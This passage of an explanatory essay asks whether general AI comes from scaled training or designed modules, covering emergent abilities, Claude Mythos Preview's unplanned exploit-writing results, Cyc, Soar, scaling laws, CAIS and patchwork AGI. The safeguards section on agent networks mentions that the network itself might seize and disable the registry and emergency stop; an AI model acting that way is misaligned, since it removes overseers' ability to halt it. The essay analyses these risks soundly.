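Going from 0.5 to 0.8 looks like very little progress in the last column alone, but the next step, half as large, adds 49 percentage points there. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the argument in similar terms: accuracy can jump while the model's underlying prediction error falls smoothly.

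Several researchers replied that this explanation is incomplete. Wei and colleagues had already tried marking schemes that give partial credit on three of their tasks, and the jumps remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other jumps that remain when the marking changes, including those in modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. One of Schaeffer and colleagues' alternative measures counts the tokens that must be changed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined this measure on a task where models unscramble words. The measure improved steadily and then levelled off, and it was only weakly related to whether the model found the word.

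*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives an example, which I find hard to rebut, of how a smooth measure can improve on multiple-choice questions without any gain in knowledge. The measure, called the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose two models ignore the questions, which have four options each. One always puts 100% on A and averages 1.5, while the other puts 25% on each option and scores 0.75, half as much.

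Both sides are probably partly right. A smooth underlying improvement can produce an abrupt change in what a model can do, and the abrupt change is usually the one that matters. For example, a model that can complete only nine-tenths of an attack on a computer can't break in. But if there is a smooth underlying quantity, someone who measures it may be able to predict the change.

More recent work suggests that some abilities appear suddenly, however they are scored. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting point. On one task, which was to continue a sequence by copying what had come earlier, they tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, a smooth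 measure with no pass mark. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next.

The jump came at different points in training in different runs. Some of the smaller models never made it, while all 20 runs at the two largest sizes did, and larger models made it earlier on average. It came when several of the model's attention heads learned which earlier text to draw on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the version of the model from just before it, most of the ability appeared.

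These models are tiny and the tasks are simple. For most of training, the saved versions are also 1,000 steps apart, so "sudden" means within about 1,000 steps out of 143,000. Still, the result shows how both sides can have good data. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each in a jump at a different time, its average error will fall smoothly.

### Forecasting a particular ability

Forecasters can predict a model's score on a task from its other scores, its size, or signs from inside a training run. Kearns compared the first two. For each of the 19 tasks, he fitted a formula to the weakest 80% of scores and used it to predict the strongest 20%, which is roughly like using today's models to predict tomorrow's. Predicting from size alone gave an average error of 3.56. Estimating a model's abilities from the other 18 tasks reduced the error to 1.47 with an existing method and 1.16 with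 his own, although the difference between the two methods could easily be chance.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. His own method's error was 0.08 for questions about a table of penguins and 5.88 for working out when somebody could have done something. So forecasts for the same models can be excellent for one kind of reasoning and nearly useless for another.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict when an ability will appear during a training run, giving a range of dates. To check for false alarms, it included 18 runs in which the ability could not develop because the training data or network design ruled it out. The method raised no false alarms in these runs, which is encouraging, but a method with a true false-alarm rate of 15% would still raise none in 18 runs about 5% of the time.

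All these methods can estimate when a model will gain an ability only after someone has named that ability and written a test for it, so developers can't use them to decide which tests to write.

### Hacking skills that nobody trained for

The best-documented case of a dangerous ability arising as a by-product is in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and restricted access to it because it was so good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

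Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. The earlier model, Opus 4.6, wrote two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. In another test, on about 7,000 entry points into open-source software, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none. Anthropic engineers with no training in security asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

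An exploit works only if every step in it works, so some of this jump may come from multiplying the success rates of the steps, as with the ten-token answer. If an exploit took ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 63% to 95% would raise the overall rate from 1% to 60%.

Outside organizations have confirmed part of this account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Someone extending the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of skill in about November, so its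 arrival in April was moderately surprising.

Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to well over twice their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use for this purpose, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

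How far this supports the view that abilities emerge from scale depends on what "not explicitly trained" covers. That description is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't inspect the training data. Anthropic had also put a lot of deliberate work into coding, and a programmer who can repair a flaw already understands most of what an attacker needs to know. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements make the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. So the hacking skills look like a by-product of targeted training in a related skill. This is very different from designing a module for hacking, but it also involves more than adding text and chips.

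### Skills that did not come along

Anthropic's next release shows that a model's general ability can improve without its hacking improving too. Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 overall, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, judged the two similar at cybersecurity in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by ITPro that it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" these skills. Those efforts may have worked, or the general gains may have been too small to improve hacking anyway. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare the model with a copy trained without those efforts.

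Other skills have needed separate investment. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's focus on coding did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics, and that developers are paying for training exercises tailored to particular industries. If general improvement were enough to produce these abilities, much of that money would be wasted.

Leading models also differed widely at hacking in mid-2026. Epoch AI lists results on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to complete a whole simulated attack:

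| Model | Developer | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |

The test counts only complete attacks, so a model that completes most of the steps every time scores zero, the same as one that can't begin. A regulator who wanted warning would need to know how many steps each model completed before it failed.

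Cybersecurity skills are also easier to detect than most, since a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works. A plan for making a pathogen can only be tested in a laboratory, so a developer might take much longer to notice that its model had gained that skill as a by-product.

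## The historical record of hand-designed architectures and scaled training

Several groups have tried to build general intelligence by roughly the method required in the four-step argument, working out what a mind needs and fitting the pieces together. Others relied on simple learning methods and faster computers. The history of AI allows a rough comparison of the two strategies.

### Cyc

As a student, Douglas Lenat wrote a program that explored mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb, such as generalising any concept that had very few examples. It rediscovered prime numbers and then ran out of interesting things to try. Lenat concluded that a program needs a large stock of common sense before it can keep learning, and in 1984 he started Cyc to provide it. The plan was for his staff to enter this common sense by hand, as statements in logic, until Cyc had enough to learn the rest by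 reading.

The planners estimated that this would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that after eleven years the staff had put in about 100 person-years and entered roughly a million statements. Yuxi Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

Cyc found some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider trading. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other from a common-sense rule that people who sit together do. But the company's staff still had to interview experts and feed in documents for each customer, and Cyc never reached the stage at which it would learn by itself. Liu found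 no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc. It never competed on public benchmarks, so outsiders can't say exactly how far it got.

Cyc received about as much effort as its planners asked for, so a shortage of staff can't fully explain its results. However, it mostly tested whether people can write down the *knowledge* a mind needs, so it is weaker evidence about Tooby's argument, which is about specialised *programs*.

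### Soar, ACT-R and the Society of Mind

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes on which researchers build programs for particular tasks. Soar is one of the best known. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created its first version in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Its main relative is ACT-R. Laird explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) that Soar's developers mainly want to build general AI agents, while ACT-R's developers mainly want to model human behaviour.

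Both have a working memory for the current situation and goals, a procedural memory for skills, a declarative memory for facts and experiences, and modules for perception and movement. The modules communicate almost entirely through working memory, in a repeating cycle:

1. Perception adds any changes in the surroundings to working memory.
2. Rules in procedural memory check whether their conditions match what is there.
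3. The system selects one action from those that match, partly by how useful each is likely to be.
4. The action changes working memory. It may also request a fact from declarative memory or start a movement.

In models of people, each cycle of selecting and applying an action takes about 50 milliseconds, so a second of thought is about 20 cycles. When Soar cannot select an action, it treats the choice as a new problem and works on it with the same cycle.

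Neither architecture has a standard module for planning or for language. Laird says such abilities come from long sequences of cycles. So even the best-known hand-built designs are closer to a general solver with several memories than to Tooby's collection of specialists. But many ACT-R programs add modules for their particular task, which suggests the general parts weren't always enough.

Soar's most impressive application was probably TacAir-Soar, but it was built for a single job, controlling simulated military aircraft. According to *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, it could carry out most of the missions the United States military flies in fixed-wing aircraft.

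*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) surveyed 84 architectures and more than 900 projects that used them. None of the architectures came close to covering even the survey's restricted list of abilities. Most also failed to carry skills from one task to the next, because researchers built a separate model, or chose new settings or a new knowledge base, for each task. This is a serious failure for a route to general intelligence, though one exception could do eight unrelated tasks.

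Marvin Minsky's Society of Mind is the closest of these designs to massive modularity. In the late 1960s Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built a robot that looked at structures made of children's blocks and copied them. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp, and no method of seeing worked well alone. Minsky came to think that a mind is a huge collection of simple "agents", none of them intelligent by itself. He also proposed ways for them to work together. For example, a "K-line" records which agents were active when the mind solved a problem, and switches them on again when a similar problem comes up.

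*Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) explains that few people ever tried to build much of Minsky's theory, partly because he presented it in fragments. The theory is therefore untested rather than failed. The robot that inspired it is poor evidence for it today, because neural networks have since learned to recognise objects without hundreds of hand-written programs.

### The bet on computation

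In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from this history that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in knowledge can help during a single research project, but over a longer period computers get much faster, and general methods benefit more from the added speed.

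Sutton's first example is chess. Most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. He tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a passage reproduced in *The bitter lesson of AI research*, he concludes that researchers should stop building in ideas about space or objects, and build in only methods that can discover them.

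The chess example shows that computation can outperform human knowledge, but it isn't evidence about generality, because the winning program could only play chess. Supporting Sutton's argument required a system that could do more kinds of tasks as it grew.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had a similar design to its predecessor GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet when users put a few examples in the prompt, it could translate, unscramble anagrams or do simple arithmetic without further training. The pseudonymous writer Gwern stressed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that nobody had designed it to learn from examples this way. He took this as support for the hypothesis that intelligence comes from simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience on a large enough scale.

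Gwern also suggested how prediction could produce a general skill. A network can store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space it would need for a procedure that adds any two numbers, so memorising is easier when there is little training data. But text from the whole internet contains too many sums to store, and at some point learning a procedure for addition becomes the easier way to predict them. The same could apply to learning from examples. This account is plausible, but GPT-3's success doesn't show that it is correct.

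Unlike Sutton's reading of history, the scaling hypothesis was also a prediction made before the main evidence came in. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* made a similar prediction in 2015, calling simple architectures with general learning methods "perhaps the only viable path" to AGI. A year later, Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey because it offered no unified model of intelligence.

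GPT-3's training run cost about $5 million by the estimate Gwern cites, a fortieth of what Cyc cost. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the work of everyone who wrote the training text. The writing is probably the most important omission. If each of Cyc's 30 million rules were 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long, the rules would total 600 million tokens, about a five-hundredth of what GPT-3 trained on.

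### The scaling law, term by term

The best-known of the scaling laws that encouraged developers to pay for larger models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The other terms are:

- **E** is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It isn't zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
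- **A/N^α** is the extra error from having only N parameters.
- **B/D^β** is the extra error from training on only D tokens.

The researchers fitted the formula to more than 400 models and estimated E at about 1.69. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives their other values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. Using ten times as many parameters divides the size term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and using ten times as much text divides the data term by about 1.9. Each further gain therefore requires a much larger increase in parameters or text than the last.

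DeepMind tested the formula by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computation as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times as much text:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
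| E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted error (L) | 1.993 | 1.937 |

On these figures, even an infinitely large model trained on only 300 billion tokens would have an error of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla also outperformed GPT-3 and a model with 530 billion parameters (*EfficientLLM*, 2025).

Chinchilla's advantage came from dividing the budget better, so it is a gain from method, not scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the new division was equivalent to multiplying computation by 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by four for the largest models of the period. The division didn't rely on any knowledge about language, objects or people, so it is the kind of general method that Sutton recommends.

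The formula doesn't predict which abilities a model will have, which matters for whether general AI could arrive unplanned. L is an average over all the text, so it can barely change when a model gets much better at one skill. If a skill affects one token in 10,000 and the model's error on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the model has gone from hopeless to good at the skill, but L has fallen by only 0.0004. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls this average error an imperfect proxy for performance on tasks.

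The formula also assumes that no training text is repeated. Repeating text helps less and less, and *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes how researchers have adjusted the formula for this. The fitted numbers also depend on the network design and the kind of text, so a developer who changes either has to measure them again. They apply only to pre-training, not to the reinforcement learning that now follows it.

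### How much engineering a frontier model contains

A current frontier system is far from a plain network that somebody has fed the internet. People make detailed decisions about at least five parts of it:

| Part | What people decide | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Which sources to keep, remove or repeat | The grammar, facts and skills in the text |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | The exercises and the scoring, such as a faulty program and the tests a repair must pass | How to solve the exercises |
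| Tools | Which programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter | When to call them and with what input |
| Memory | Where the model can save notes and how it retrieves them | What to save |
| Agent software | The loop that carries out the model's commands and returns the results | Which command to give next |

The last two resemble Soar. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) made the connection explicit, using Soar's memories and decision cycle as a guide to AI agents built on language models. The main difference is that people wrote most of a Soar agent's rules, while these newer agents rely instead on what the language model has learned.

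Scaled training also takes a lot of human labour. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of reasoning tests, writes in the 2025 edition of *Deep Learning with Python* that more than 25,000 people work full time on training data for language models, reviewing failures and supplying better answers. He gives no source for the figure, which covers the whole industry. If it is roughly right, they do more than twelve times as much work in a year as Cyc's staff did in four decades. People now write examples, exercises and corrections instead of rules.

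This matters for step 2 of the argument, the claim that people must design the parts. A developer that builds thousands of programming exercises is deliberately producing a skill, and Epoch AI's evidence of heavy spending on tailored exercises suggests that many skills need such help. But the developer decides only what the model should practise. It doesn't have to know which neurons will carry out the skill or how they will exchange information with the rest of the network, which was the part Tooby expected to be so hard.

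*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Even so, growth in computation contributed more to the overall improvement. These estimates concern prediction error in pre-training, so they don't cover the reasoning methods and agent software that came later.

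Chollet's ARC-AGI tests provide evidence on this question. In the first version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet reports that between 2019 and 2025 developers scaled up their basic language models about 50,000-fold, yet scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. So a new method raised scores far more than the increase in model size had, although the last 12 points took a hundred times more computation.

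Agent software can matter as much. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 with the standard test setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The software around the model therefore added about 30 points, but it could only help because the model was already capable. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that all frontier models scored under 1%.

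### The continuing case for built-in structure

Chollet objects to scale because he thinks a trained network stores millions of small procedures but can't recombine them to deal with something new. He expects future systems to combine networks, which are good at perception and intuition, with algorithmic modules that search and reason exactly. He points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an early example, and says most of its intelligence lay in search procedures that people wrote.

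His claim about novelty has held up poorly. In the same book he wrote that models could be helpless on a puzzle with no direct equivalent in their training data, and he offered ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, as a test. o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, according to the *ARC-AGI-2* paper by Chollet and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to Mowshowitz's post. Chollet could reply that developers can get a high score on any fixed test by training a model on enough similar problems, and that intelligence means learning new skills *efficiently*. That is a fair point about what the score measures, but it is narrower than his original objection. The AlphaGo example is also less clear than he suggests. Gwern notes that AlphaZero, a later version, played at a professional level even without search.

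Chollet was right that making basic language models bigger would not be enough to solve his puzzles. But this doesn't support step 2, because he expects future hybrid systems, including their algorithmic parts, to be learned "with little or no human involvement".

In his obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says he has spent his whole career arguing for combining neural networks with symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit statements. Current practice partly supports him. Chollet put language models' accuracy at adding large numbers at only about 70% when they worked unaided. A model that instead writes and runs a short Python program gets the sum right every time, by combining a neural network with a symbolic system. But the Python interpreter is a general tool that already existed, and the model learned to use it. Nobody had to write down common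 sense in logic first, as Lenat had thought necessary.

Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the networks behind modern computer vision, proposed a more thoroughly modular design in 2022. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (2026) summarises its main ideas as predictive world models, planning and hierarchical reasoning. The design has separate modules for perception, short-term memory, predicting what will happen (the world model), judging how bad an outcome would be, choosing actions, and configuring the other modules for the task at hand. In late 2025 LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to pursue world models.

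LeCun thinks predicting text is a poor way to learn how the physical world works. Han and colleagues found neurons for physical reasoning in models that had learned from text, which counts against the strongest version of this view. Their finding doesn't show that text is enough to control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, and LeCun's case is stronger there. No system built to his full design has yet matched the breadth of a frontier language model. If one does, it will support only a weak form of step 2, because engineers would choose the modules but training would supply most of their contents, much as in a mixture-of-experts model.

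Besides wasting data and energy, current systems have two practical weaknesses, according to Salatiello's 2026 review. They often lose old skills when they learn new ones, and they have trouble combining skills in ways they haven't practised. Separate modules should help with the loss of old skills, since engineers could add or replace one without retraining the rest. Saving notes outside the network only works around this problem, because the network itself learns nothing. The trouble with combining skills is harder to reconcile with recent results, such as the many browser exploits that Mythos Preview wrote, each of which had to combine several steps.

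Salatiello concedes that modular architectures are hard to design well and suggests taking the list of modules from the brain. But neuroscientists still disagree about whether a typical brain region has a single function, so the brain may not provide the clear list engineers would need.

### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

Scaled training has clearly produced broader systems than hand-designed architectures have, but the two approaches have never had equal funding. Frontier models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, while most cognitive architectures came from small academic groups, and nobody has given Soar or the Society of Mind a comparable budget.

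Some of this funding gap comes from the methods themselves. A faster computer lets Cyc apply its rules more quickly, but people still have to write new ones. Training a neural network with more chips and text can directly lower its error. Investors therefore had good reason to put more money into neural networks, and equal funding would not necessarily have produced equal results. It might still have led someone to a designed architecture that, unlike Cyc, learns its contents and improves with scale.

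The scaled route also benefited from timing. When Lenat began, there was very little digital text for a network to learn from. Researchers could already train neural networks on small problems, but the networks scaled poorly, and no theory suggested that they would ever scale well. In 1995, neither route had produced general intelligence, though the hand-designed route had produced a million hand-written statements and the scaled route had produced little. The comparison could change again if a future method learns from far less data.

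The projects also had different goals. A good ACT-R model should make the mistakes that people make, and more than a third of the projects in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey simulated psychological experiments. Their failure to produce general AI is weak evidence about whether ACT-R is a good theory of human thought.

Hand-designed architectures and scaled training are merging, which makes it harder to credit either one alone. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models generate rules for Soar from ordinary language, which removes some of the hand-writing that held such systems back. Meanwhile, frontier developers have surrounded their networks with memories, tools and decision loops that a Soar programmer from the 1980s would recognise. But they have not had to specify a separate part for each kind of thinking, which was the work that was expected to make general intelligence such a long project.

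## General ability from many separate AI systems

General ability might also come from separate AI systems working together, each with a limited job and perhaps a different owner. Minsky's Society of Mind also had many simple agents, but one group of designers would have built them all. If separately owned systems can together produce general intelligence, step 3 of the four-step argument is wrong, because people could design every part without anyone running a large, coordinated project.

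### Comprehensive AI Services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) called this idea Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Drexler, an engineer, was challenging the assumption that very advanced AI would be a single agent with long-term goals. He used "service" to mean an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. A superhuman translation service might need to know a lot about history and engineering, but it would still only translate the text it was given.

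General ability would grow in roughly four stages:

1. Developers build services for separate tasks, such as translating text or recognising images.
2. Some services take over parts of AI research, such as designing and testing new systems.
3. Together these research services can develop a new service on request, by training a system or combining existing ones.
4. The whole collection can then take on almost any task, although no single service can.

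Most of the generality comes from the third stage, and Drexler treats the ability to develop new capabilities as equivalent to general intelligence. But a service that can produce a competent system for any task is hardly narrow itself, so his model may still require building general intelligence within that one service.

Drexler thought this arrangement would be safer than a single agent. People can inspect what one service sends to another and limit the information each service receives, but they can't easily see what happens inside a neural network.

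### Would a single integrated system do better?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in many difficult jobs before any single system could do nearly everything. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he doubted that services could compete with integrated systems for long. He argued that many tasks are hard to divide between services. While writing his essay, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to a "writing" service. He also argued that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services needed similar abilities, merging them would be more efficient.

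Ngo objects to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify or understand, but he accepts that a general AI might be modular inside. He therefore disagrees with step 2 of the four-step argument but not with step 1.

Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, expected services to come first, because they need less computation, and a single system to overtake them later. He pointed out that in vision and language, end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once to improve its final output, had beaten systems that people assembled from separate stages. Drexler replied that there are probably few direct links between skills as different as organic chemistry and ancient Greek, so putting both in one network gains little. Han and colleagues' results partly support both views, because they found that different kinds of reasoning used largely separate neurons, which had formed inside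 a single network.

The economist Robin Hanson compared the dispute to an old one about firms. His *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes two ways AI could be "lumpy". Innovation is lumpy if a few huge advances matter more than many small ones, and Hanson had long argued that it rarely is, so one small project is unlikely to leap ahead of everyone else. Tasks are lumpy if splitting a large job among several suppliers makes it much less efficient. Drexler's model works only if tasks are not lumpy, but Ngo and Shah think many are.

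Hanson sided mostly with Drexler, using an analogy to firms. Firms usually do something themselves only when it needs close coordination or is hard to put in a contract. Otherwise they buy it, so smaller suppliers survive and industries don't each end up with one giant firm, as Marx and Engels expected they would. The analogy is useful but can't settle the question, because it leaves open how much coordination thinking requires. Writing Ngo's essay, for example, is a job that would be very hard to put in a contract.

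### What foundation models changed

Drexler's report appeared a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2. Critics later said Drexler's report had overlooked foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt cheaply to many tasks. Building a separate system for each task and adapting one general model differ mostly in cost. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, so automating 100 tasks costs $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each additional task costs only $1 billion, and all 100 cost about $1.1 trillion.

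On these invented figures, automation would stay rare until someone paid for the general model, then spread very quickly. Hanson thought this kind of large lump unlikely. A few rich developers would also supply the models behind most services. Specialised versions would still exist, because small models are cheaper to run, but they would be derived from a general one.

Drexler revisited his report in 2023. He said he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single technology, the language model, can translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he maintained that his account fitted the world quite well, since companies adapt general models to particular jobs and connect them to other software. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful single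 agents were more valuable.

Under that defence, CAIS still describes how people use AI, but it explains much less about where general ability comes from, because the model is already general before anyone turns it into services.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind revived the idea for AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are each less than generally intelligent. They have four main reasons:

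1. **Agents have complementary skills.** One model can answer PhD-level questions and fail at something trivial, while another has different gaps.
2. **Agents have different tools.** One can search the web and another can run code. The software around an agent often improves it in one field at the expense of others, which makes agents more specialised.
3. **Shared protocols let agents delegate.** The Model Context Protocol connects AI systems to tools and data in a standard way, and Agent2Agent lets agents communicate with one another. An agent that lacks a skill could use such protocols to find another that has it.
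4. **Markets reward specialists.** The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so buyers choose cheaper agents that are good enough, and agents may eventually buy skills from one another.

Tomašev and colleagues think general ability could emerge gradually, as the systems accumulate skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduces better software for assigning tasks. It might not need a central coordinator. People could fill the remaining gaps, for example by doing physical jobs, while the network of AI systems sets the goals.

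They illustrate the hypothesis with a financial report. Suppose agent A can plan and write but can't access the web. It asks agent B to find a company's filings and the latest market news. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, finds that revenue rose from $80 million to $92 million while profit stayed at $10 million. Agent D runs code to calculate that revenue grew by 15% and that the profit margin fell from 12.5% to 10.9%. Agent A combines this with the news and writes the report, which none of the four could have produced alone.

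However, agents B and D mostly contribute access to the web and to a program that runs code. If A had a search engine, a document reader and a Python interpreter, it could probably write the report by itself. The example also has someone's orchestrator directing the agents, and it covers only one kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues set a much higher bar for patchwork AGI. The network must routinely solve tasks no member can solve, across a broad enough range of fields to count as general.

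Better models also reduce the need for a patchwork of systems. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could complete only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that the best public models could complete newer, harder tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If single models keep improving at this rate, one of them may become generally intelligent before any network does.

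### Who would run the safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection, in the hope that a failure in one won't coincide with failures in the others:

| Layer | Examples | Who would have to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections to the outside world, registered identities, automatic halts, deposits that agents lose if they cause harm | Whoever operates the market |
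| Safety of each agent | Resistance to attack, a reliable off switch, a separate sandbox for each agent | Developers, with certifiers to check them |
| Monitoring | Tracking of sudden jumps in ability, attempts to break the system, investigation after accidents | Independent overseers with the power to intervene, helped by automated systems |
| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Governments, courts, auditors and insurers |

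Under one of the market rules, an agent that adds text to a shared database could pay a fee that rises with the text's similarity to what is already there, because near-duplicates make searching slower and less accurate for everyone else.

The first layer requires a market that somebody controls. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a patchwork that forms spontaneously, and nobody on the open internet can make agents register or pay a deposit. They propose keeping the agents' market separate from the internet, the banks and critical infrastructure. But agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, so every useful connection also weakens the barrier, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Safety checks also cost money, which could put careful agents at a disadvantage.

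Central controls create another danger, because powerful people or the network itself might take over the registry and the emergency stop and disable them or use them as weapons. An operator or government could respond only if it could observe the network, which is a separate problem.

### Do teams beat one agent at equal cost?

When reports find that teams of agents outperform single agents, the teams have usually used much more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to compare them fairly by giving both the same instructions, tools and total number of reasoning tokens, in 260 combinations of model, task and type of team. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In others they debated as equals, followed a coordinator, or did both.

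| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The last two columns show relative changes, so +81% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3%.

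The large gain came on a task very similar to the example Tomašev and colleagues chose. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings, and neither has to wait for the other. In crafting, however, each action depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

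Coordination also leaves fewer reasoning tokens for each turn. Each attempt used about 4,800 reasoning tokens. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, or about 670 tokens per turn, while teams with both a coordinator and debate averaged 44.3 turns, or about 110 tokens per turn.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If that is right, teams will help less on any given task as models improve. But the office work in the table is an exception, and the statistical effect behind the threshold was no longer significant once they accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. They used only six benchmarks and models from 2025 or earlier.

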